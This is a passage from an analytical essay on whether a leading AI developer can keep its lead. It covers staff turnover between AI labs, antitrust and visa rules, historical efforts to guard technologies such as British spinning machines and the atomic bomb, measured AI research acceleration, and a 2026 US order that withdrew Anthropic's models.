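The first column partly measures growth, because a company that is expanding fast hires many people for each one it loses. If staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and the company makes *r* hires per departure, departures equal *g*/(*r* − 1) of the staff at the start of the year. This gives an annual departure rate of about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but Anthropic seems to keep its people better than OpenAI.

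SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Google lost famous researchers to both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week, when Shazeer joined OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic (Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

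### Does talent gather at the leader?

These numbers give some support to the idea that success attracts talent. Anthropic has the top model on Epoch AI's index and the most favorable flow of staff. But it was already growing fast when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so its later lead can't explain its earlier hiring. Several DeepMind employees told Nolan that shares in companies about to go public were part of the attraction. Anthropic has since gone public, so new recruits can no longer get shares before the listing, and early staff may soon be rich enough to leave.

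A strong reputation can also fade. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. During the decline, the company tightened its rules on publishing, including a six-month delay for some papers. Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. The timing fits, but DeepMind was also shifting from open-ended research to products, and rivals were offering more money. If the stricter rules did contribute, secrecy lowered δ by restricting what was published but also raised it by making researchers harder to attract.

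Some of the most important departures create new competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI was ahead of them. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop. Alphabet, Google's parent company, helped fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), so it may profit if the startup does well. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded a company that investors now value at $5.1 billion. Younger people are also starting companies. SignalFire (2026) found that 2025 graduates of top American computer science programs were twice as likely to call themselves founders as 2022 graduates.

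Knowledge may also leave the country. In November 2026, 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* relayed a report that a researcher who had led work on ChatGPT's voice mode had returned to China. According to an unconfirmed rumor, he was joining Tencent. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, so such cases are still exceptions.

On balance, top researchers are concentrated in a handful of companies, but they aren't increasingly gathering at one. Higher pay attracts them more reliably than a company's rank in AI does, and Meta could pay more than companies that were ahead of it.

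### Antitrust and immigration rules

American courts have said that a company can break the law by hiring people only to keep them from a competitor. In *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990), a software company lost such a claim because its rival had given its new hires real work. AI developers that hire researchers from competitors would easily pass that test.

Staff-acquisition deals are more exposed to merger review. Companies must report large mergers to American authorities in advance, but hiring people and taking a non-exclusive license usually fall outside that duty. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had gained a team together with its know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too small a competitor for its loss to matter much. It might not clear a deal in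 which a leader took the team of a strong follower.

Competition law also bars leading developers from agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, which would be the cheapest way for them to keep their researchers. In 2010 Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies settled a US government case over such agreements, and four of the six later agreed to pay employees $415 million.

Immigration rules matter because so many researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled workers. The charge is small for a company that offers someone millions, but it is over a quarter of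 a junior researcher's yearly pay and could deter a startup. Such a rule favors the largest American employers over small ones and leaves more talent for other countries.

### If AI does the research

The value of researchers to a leader depends on how much of the work people still do. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to *L*^*s* × *C*^(1 − *s*), where *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is compute, and *s* measures how much the pace depends on researchers rather than compute. If *s* is 0.5, losing half the researchers or half the compute slows research by 29%. If AI takes over most of the work and *s* falls to 0.1, losing half the researchers slows research by only 7%, while losing half the compute slows it by 46%.

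At that stage, hiring away a follower's team would do it little harm if it had enough chips and a capable model to run on them. A leader would gain more from buying compute. Epoch AI expects companies that can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research more than their rivals do, which might widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026 it described the speedup so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing.

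Some researchers' pay may rise before it falls. While AI still needs direction, one person with good judgment can guide far more work than before, and a poor choice of experiments wastes far more compute. The few people who choose the experiments could therefore become more valuable, even as most other researchers become less so.

If a leader no longer needed most of its researchers and dismissed them, they could take what they know to followers, and in California it couldn't forbid them to work there. The leader may find it worthwhile to keep paying them not to join followers, as DeepMind has paid departing staff in London. It would not have to pay for long, because the faster its AI progressed, the sooner their knowledge would be out of date.

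## Past attempts to keep a technology from rivals

Long before AI existed, governments classified research, banned exports of machines, bought up raw materials and tried to keep skilled workers from their rivals. The table compares five attempts. Each lead runs from the leader's first practical use of the technology to a rival's first comparable success, so the figures are approximate.

| What the leader guarded | Main means | Length of the lead | How rivals caught up |
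|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian clear glass, from about 1450 | Ban on glassmakers working abroad | About a century | Glassmakers left |
| British water-powered cotton spinning, from 1771 | Bans on emigration and on exporting machines | About 20 years over the United States | Workers left |
| American atomic bomb, from 1945 | Secrecy law, purchases of uranium | 4 years | Own research, new uranium, spies |
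| IBM's main computers of the 1960s | Export bans agreed among allies | About 7 years over the Soviet bloc | Copying |
| American stealth aircraft, from 1983 | Secrecy, difficulty of manufacture | 34 years over China | Long development program |

Even with full access to the technology, a rival would have needed time to build it. Protection therefore accounts for only part of the length of each lead, and sometimes for very little, so the length does not measure how well the protection worked.

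### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

A British law of 1718 forbade skilled workers to emigrate, when the government mainly feared losing ironworkers and watchmakers. Foreign recruiters kept coming anyway. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, who was born near Manchester, spent decades collecting tools and recruiting English workers for the French government. Parliament responded with more bans. According to *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), they covered textiles, metalworking, glass, pottery and paper by 1786, and from 1799 luring away a coal miner was as serious an offense as luring away a factory worker.

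The bans did not stop workers from memorizing designs and taking them abroad. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship under Arkwright's former partner, memorized the design of the machines, and sailed for America in 1789, aged 21. A merchant in Rhode Island hired him, and he had similar machines running there by the end of 1790.

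Some emigrants also took their tools. The cutler Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England. He answered with a line of satirical verse that blames a false oath on whoever demands the oath, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, settled in what is now Belgium in 1799 and built wool-spinning machines. In 1817 his son John founded a works at Seraing, near Liège, that later made iron, steam engines and locomotives. John reportedly boasted that new English inventions reached Seraing within ten days. The British export ban probably helped his business, because continental manufacturers could not legally buy the same machines from Manchester.

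Parliament let workers emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, with exceptions by license. A mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that he was not allowed to ship there. Jeremy found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a set of notes on Jeremy's research. The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the ban sacrificed the interests of British machine makers. Parliament ended the ban in 1843.

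Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much delay these laws caused. Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, explains the timing of transfers to the Philadelphia region by market forces, technical constraints, and efforts to help or hinder the transfers. France remained well behind Britain in cotton spinning, but Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, doubts that the machinery ban was the reason. New England faced the same ban and adopted some advanced machines before Lancashire did.

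Being cut off from a leader can also push a follower to build its own industry. During the Napoleonic Wars, some parts of the French Empire lost more of their trade with Britain than others. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) found that the regions that lost more trade added more mechanized spinning capacity, and that their industry remained more productive for decades. This is evidence about losing access to British goods, not British machines. The machines took time to master. Productivity in French mechanized spinning varied widely between mills in 1806 and had risen by 82% by 1840, according to a VoxEU column.

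Most of the world did not industrialize even after Britain lifted its bans. One possible reason, given in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025), is that few people outside Western Europe could read about the technology in their own language. In 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. The Japanese government then paid for technical dictionaries and large numbers of translations. Between 1883 and 1896, manufactured goods tripled as a share of Japan's exports, and growth was fastest in the industries for which British patents held the most useful knowledge. Those industries did not grow faster than others in other poor countries, or in Japan before the translations. For these countries, the inability to read and use public knowledge was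 a bigger obstacle than any British law.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. In between, the American government tried to keep knowledge and uranium from other countries.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. It came too late to stop the most damaging disclosures. The government had published a technical history of the bomb project days after bombing Hiroshima, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already described the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in detail. The law also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested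 it in 1952.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, led the effort to control uranium. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents for mentions of deposits in more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the ore. The trust secured exclusive rights to the output of the richest mine, in the Belgian Congo, and Groves paid for the whole effort with tens of millions of dollars held in his personal bank account to hide it from Congress, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

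In December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium from countries then producing it, but only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that might be developed if cost were no object. The rest of these deposits lay in the Soviet Union and Argentina. Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its ore unless it completely disregarded the cost of production.

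The Soviet government did disregard it. Its geologists searched the whole country, and its first ore came mostly from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet ore often contained only 1% to 2% uranium, while the best ore under American control contained at least 50%, so each ton of uranium took 25 to 50 times as much ore. By 1948 the mines produced enough for a full-scale program.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

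Some American officials expected the atomic monopoly to be short. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, argued in 1944 that a free country could not keep the secret for long, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Henry Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Harry Truman before the first test that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely. His later *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* gave a range of four to twenty years for how long it might last.

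Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that Groves expected the Soviet Union to take twenty years to build an atomic bomb, and that Truman thought it would never succeed. The intelligence forecasts in the table come from Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Source and date of the forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | 1949 to 1965 |
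| Groves, 1945 | About 1965 |
| American intelligence, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Groves, June 1948 | 1955 or later, even with American blueprints |
| American intelligence, July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| American intelligence, August 24, 1949 | Unchanged, five days before the test |

Groves had asked American industrialists how long the Soviet Union would need to copy their plants. James Rafferty, the vice president of Union Carbide, guessed that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a uranium plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, if they lacked American knowledge. The president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant, guessed at least four or five years if they had the basic plans. DuPont's estimate was the relevant one, because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, and it was nearly right. Houghton blames Groves's error on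 the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the way the United States had.

Control of uranium made American forecasts of the Soviet nuclear program worse. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in East Germany reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity had no use outside nuclear work, and each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. American analysts trusted their old geological surveys over this new evidence and concluded that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for a program of that size. A leader that believes it has cut off a rival's supplies may stop looking for signs that the rival still has them.

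### How much the spies helped

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to the 1950 news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Without Fuchs, the US monopoly might have lasted four and a half to six years instead of four. The Soviet bomb would still have arrived before the date American intelligence thought most likely.

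These estimates are guesses about what would have happened without spying. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers said that their information had made the Soviet bomb possible. The scientists replied that it had spared them some dead ends but left many questions for them to answer themselves. The historian Alex Wellerstein (*Why spy?*, 2015) thinks the time saved is hard to measure because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work. Most of the effort also went into producing uranium and plutonium, where they had less help from spies.

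Wellerstein also points out that people judged secrecy by different standards. Scientists who called it futile assumed it was meant to preserve a permanent monopoly, while generals such as Groves wanted to make a rival's bomb take longer and cost more to build. By the generals' standard, secrecy and the control of uranium may have worked to some extent, although nobody knows how many months of delay they caused.

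The next American lead, in hydrogen bombs, was also short. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the first American test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. That device had a more limited design, however, and the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb comparable to the American one until 1955, three years after the United States.

### Venetian glass and Cold War export controls

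Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291, and its rules barred glassmakers from working abroad. Murano's glassmakers developed a very clear glass called cristallo in the mid-15th century, but emigrants were making similar glass in Antwerp and London by the later 16th century. In the 1660s the French government recruited mirror makers from Murano, and within about 25 years French workshops had learned to cast larger sheets than the Venetians could blow.

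Cold War export controls required many countries to cooperate. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies agreed through a committee called CoCom on which goods they would not sell to communist countries. Members often disagreed, because each ban cost someone sales. The Soviet bloc copied IBM's System/360 computers but delivered its versions about seven years after the originals, when IBM already had newer models. CoCom may have contributed to that lag, but Soviet central planning also held back the computer industry, and the two effects are hard to separate.

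Submarine propellers show how export controls can add to the protection that secrecy gives. American propellers were unusually quiet, which made submarines hard to detect. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), John Walker's spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make them, but the Soviet Union lacked milling machines accurate enough to do so. In the early 1980s, a single illegal sale by a Japanese and a Norwegian company got around the controls and gave the Soviet Union more accurate machines. Some analysts doubt how much the sale mattered, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

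### Why jet engines and stealth were harder to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since the early 20th century. Germany commissioned its first modern battleship less than three years after Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The more components there are, the more pairs can interfere with each other, and a country copying the design has to find and fix these problems without knowing how the original designers did.

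By their account, copying is quick only if the follower already has the laboratories, machines and skilled workers to use foreign knowledge, and if that knowledge spreads easily. Both conditions have become less common in weapons making. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Much of the skill needed to avoid such errors is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. An engineer with thirty years' experience may know that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain why.

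Stolen designs help less than people expect. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli says they may be out of date, or may leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but in 2019 its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Two years later, it was flying its J-20 stealth fighters with an engine of its own. The lead over China in engines has lasted for decades, but it has narrowed.

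Robert Farley objected that China is still ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli reply that the question is why stealth has spread so slowly when its scientific principles date to the 19th century. Their main comparison, between Imperial Germany and China, has a weakness because the two cases differ in more than technological complexity. Germany was already a leading scientific and industrial power, whereas China was still poor in the 1990s.

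The atomic bomb is a problem for the argument that tacit knowledge keeps rivals from copying complex technologies. Groves wrote in 1948 that even complete blueprints would not help the Soviet Union enough. He was wrong, though the bomb was extremely complex for its time. A likely reason is that a bomb has to work only once, and a few dozen were enough to end the monopoly, almost regardless of cost. A fighter engine, by contrast, has to run for thousands of hours and outperform the rival's latest model. Tacit knowledge protects a leader better when followers need to match its quality than when they only need something that works.

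### The bias toward famous failures

Well-known cases understate how often secrecy works. Historians know about Slater because he succeeded. If a company kept a process secret until it was obsolete, few outsiders would ever have heard of it. Greek fire, a burning liquid that the Byzantine navy used from the 7th century, is one of the few famous secrets that held, and its exact recipe is still unknown.

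When a lead lasts, people may make the opposite mistake and credit secrecy when the technology was mostly just hard to build. If China could not have built a good fighter engine even with the full American plans, protecting the plans added little. A better test would compare similar technologies that a leader did and did not protect, but governments choose to guard the ones they think are most valuable, which rivals also try hardest to get. Juhász and Steinwender's *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* describes the research measuring the effects of 19th-century industrial policies as still limited.

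### How AI compares

In these cases, people carried knowledge past nearly every barrier. Kokotajlo mentioned Britain's failure in his 2019 essay on AI leads, but he thought that whole economies leak much more than single AI projects. The atomic bomb is a closer comparison, since it came from one guarded project. Security officers at Los Alamos read mail and listened to phone calls but caught none of the spies there. Dean said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. If each of 150 people had a 1% chance of passing on a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 78%, compared with 11% for a dozen people. An AI leader that automated its research might be able to keep the number of people who know its secrets closer to a dozen than Groves could.

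None of these cases closely parallels the theft of model weights. Slater had to build his machines from memory, and the Soviet Union needed years to turn stolen information into plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. The thief still needs chips to run it, much as the Soviet Union needed milling machines to make its propellers, but the AI leader's main rivals already have enough chips to run a frontier model.

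Weights may also contain skill that nobody has written down. Gilli and Gilli quote a former US defense secretary and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." That is no longer true if a model has learned from experience how to do AI research, because a thief gets the model's abilities without needing to understand them. Automated research would probably also leave more of its methods in code and logs, which are easier to copy than an engineer's judgment. Andrea Gilli made a similar point about 3D printing, which may make some parts easier to reproduce because it puts their details into instructions for standard machines.

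Training methods fall somewhere between cotton machines and jet engines in how hard they are to copy. Followers have reproduced major advances such as reasoning models within months, so they have the staff and equipment to use what they learn. Chipmaking is much closer to jet engines. Chipmakers began mass production with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines around 2019, after roughly two decades of development with specialized suppliers of mirrors and lasers. Tacit knowledge therefore protects the American lead in AI mostly by making advanced chips hard for rivals to produce.

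Denying rivals chips may work for longer than denying them uranium did. The Soviet Union found ore in its own mountains and needed only enough for its first few bombs, while an AI developer needs more compute every year and depends on factories to make the chips. But the uranium case also suggests that high costs may not stop a government that thinks its survival depends on AI, since it may pay for chips that no company would find worth making.

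An export ban can also hurt the leader's own producers, as Babbage complained. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily withdrew the models everywhere (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Britain could not stop smugglers from shipping heavy machines through its main ports, but an AI company can cut off every customer within days, as long as no one else has the weights.

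AI leads are also much shorter than the leads in these cases. Fuchs saved the Soviet Union perhaps six months to two years, which shortened the American monopoly but left most of it intact. China has lagged in AI by an average of about seven months since 2023, so a leak that saved a Chinese developer as much time as Fuchs saved the Soviets could close the whole gap.

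## Whether the advantages add up to a lasting lead

Britain could not use its spinning machines to catch the workers who copied them. An AI leader may be able to use its AI for that kind of work, and the argument that this would keep it ahead has four premises:

1. A lead in AI gives its holder better security, stronger cyberattacks or more money for chips and staff.
2. These advantages slow followers by more than they cost the leader.
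3. Followers, customers and governments cannot undo the effect in time.
4. The effect grows as the capability gap widens.

If only the first three are true, the lead grows but eventually levels off. It reinforces itself only if the fourth is also true.

### What a lead already gives its holder

The best-measured benefit of better AI is faster AI research, which can widen the gap that a leader's other advantages depend on, though it does not slow a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

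Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, by METR's best estimate. The true figure probably lies between 1.5 and 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

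Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By the end of November, the head of DeepMind was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed within weeks or they measure different things.

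Writing more code does not speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's output if a line of code is worth as much as before. The true figure is lower if AI writes longer code for the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his calculation.

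AI also remains weaker at deciding what to do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

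Faster research can greatly widen the gap between leader and follower while adding little time to the lead. In the six-month example, doubling the leader's research speed widens the resting gap from 6 points to 13.5, but the follower's calendar lag grows only from 6 months to 6.8. If the follower's own research also doubles in speed, the gap is 12 points and the lag is 6 months again. If AI doubles the speed of copying too, the gap returns to 6 points and the lag falls to 3 months.

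The evidence on security also favors a leader, since companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found and fixed many more flaws. Money is less closely tied to having the best AI. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, but Meta offered researchers more than companies with better AI did. Woodward and Rogoyski call the leading developers commercially fragile because they borrow and raise far more than they earn. Their lead brings in money only while investors expect it to pay off.

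### What it costs to hold followers back

Some protective measures add little burden for a leader because it would take them anyway. It has to fix its software to keep out criminals, and it needs chips and power for its own research. These measures probably slow followers more than the leader, but the effect is modest. The measures that could slow followers most, such as keeping the best model off the market or sabotaging rivals, also risk retaliation or large losses of income.

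Withholding a model is harder to justify when several companies share the lead. If Anthropic alone stopped selling its best model, Chinese developers could distill OpenAI's or Google's instead. Anthropic would lose customers to them, and OpenAI and Google would share any benefit from slower Chinese progress. Withholding works better when one company is far ahead, or when a government makes all the leading companies do it.

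Withholding a model can also encourage theft. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could not try Mythos as a customer, so it would have to steal the model to learn what Mythos could do. Lohn added that the companies' backlogs of unrepaired security flaws make them even more attractive targets. A leader that cuts off easy access to its knowledge may therefore need much better security than before.

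Some secrecy does the leader very little harm but makes things harder for everyone else. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of the published assessment, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals learned less, but so did regulators and the public, who might need the same evidence to judge how fast AI is advancing.

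### The leader's own government

A government can take a leader's products off the market within hours. On June 12, 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. Ten days earlier, President Trump had told agencies to design a system for companies to voluntarily share new models with the government, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

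The reasons for the order are disputed. Tech Policy Press reports that another company alarmed officials by telling them it had got past Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called this a narrow misunderstanding. A single source also said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the order at first covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 26 the department exempted them and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on July 1 foreign customers regained access to Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers. Not all of them are foreign nationals, but a long ban could have slowed Anthropic's research considerably.

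An order like this can hurt a company's lead while helping its country's. For nearly three weeks Anthropic could not sell its best model abroad, but foreign developers also could not distill it through ordinary accounts. The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too, so the policy did not simply cause Anthropic's customers to switch to its main American rival.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, concluded that the government, not the companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. An article in Tech Policy Press describes this as, in effect, a licensing system. Government control is the most immediate obstacle for a company that wants to use its lead to dominate others, because its government has more reason to intervene as its AI becomes more powerful.

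Antitrust law works much more slowly. American law lets a company win a monopoly by making a better product but does not let it keep the monopoly by shutting out competitors. The US government sued Google over its dominance in internet search in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began. An AI lead measured in months could be over, or beyond challenge, before such a case ended.

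As a remedy in the Google case, the judge ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors. A similar order against an AI leader would raise the diffusion rate δ. The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage a company from buying up inputs or locking in suppliers, even if no court ever rules.

### Customers and allies who look elsewhere

Customers can leave faster than a court can act. The day after the June order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai must have started training the model long before then, so the order could have affected only the release date and the advertising.

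Chinese open-weight models were gaining users well before June. On the marketplace OpenRouter, their share of use rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so these figures probably overstate the shift among businesses generally. Anthropic says that large companies still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones, and that investors have doubts about how the Chinese models will make money.

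A customer who switches to a cheaper model reduces the leader's income but does not improve the follower's AI. If that model is open-weight, the follower may also earn little from the switch, because anyone can run the model without paying its developer. Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge for anything but its newest abilities. This limit reduces the leader's ability to outbid others for chips and staff more than it narrows the capability gap.

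A government could try to protect the leader's home market. After Kimi K3 appeared, US officials considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese models, according to Just Security. Such a restriction would not stop customers in other countries from using them. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have both built national models on Alibaba's Qwen.

Allies that fear losing access may build their own systems even at great expense. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order to American control of the GPS satellites. Europe built Galileo, a rival system, because the United States could cut off its allies' access to GPS, even though it had not done so. After the order, the French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that someone might switch off overnight.

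Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began offering services in 2016, about 14 years after European governments agreed to develop it. Allies' efforts to duplicate a leader's AI may likewise come too late to affect the race. They may not make those allies independent either, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, which may be good enough for many uses but still leaves the state behind the leader.

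Allies have more power as suppliers, because American developers depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. If an American leader tried to keep all the gains from AI, ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and make a deal with a follower. Kokotajlo thinks a leader with superintelligence could get around such a supplier by hacking it, hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Copying ASML's machines, which took two decades to develop, would still take time.

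Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rivals will find a way around any single point of control. They probably will, given enough time. But if a leader needs only two years, a workaround that takes three would come too late. Anyone who expects diffusion to end a lead therefore has to show that it would happen soon enough.

### Whether the effect grows with the gap

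Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute compounds, because it leads to better methods and, as AI does more of the research, better models that help build the next ones. Other evidence suggests that the hardware gap, at least, is growing. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and says the difference could reach 17 times by 2027.

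But a growing gap in chips supports the fourth premise, that a lead in AI reinforces itself, only if the leader's better AI causes the gap to grow, for example by designing better chips or making the leader's secrets harder to steal. China's difficulty in manufacturing chips and American export controls could widen the gap even if both countries had equally good AI models.

Past results don't show a lead compounding. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity in the mid-2020s, and the gap between their best models still narrowed. People who expect a lead to compound can reply that AI did little of the research then. METR thinks other causes contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, so AI has been the main cause for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether a lead will compound.

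The acceleration could soon become much larger. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it, and that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

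Even acceleration on that scale would not guarantee a permanent lead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Followers may also face no such bottleneck once they have similar models. The gap would reach the tipping point in the race model only if the leader's AI also made copying much harder, and METR did not study that.

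Resistance to a leader may also grow as its lead widens. A model far better than any other is more valuable to steal, and it gives rivals a stronger motive for sabotage and the leader's own government more reason to take control. For the lead to keep widening, the leader's ability to hold others back has to grow faster than that resistance.

### How one country might outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country might come to dominate without attacking anyone, though he calls the argument speculative and tentative. Economic growth has been roughly exponential, so two countries growing at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then turn its output directly into more workers, who would produce still more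 output.

His simple model of this is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, while the other has 40% and grows at 2%. These numbers are illustrative.

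| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A few months later the formula gives infinite output, so it must break down before then. But the result requires only a long enough period in which larger economies grow faster.

Trade weakens the argument. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with each other, they would act as one economy three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country, or a group of countries that trade with each other, needs to start with more than half of world output.

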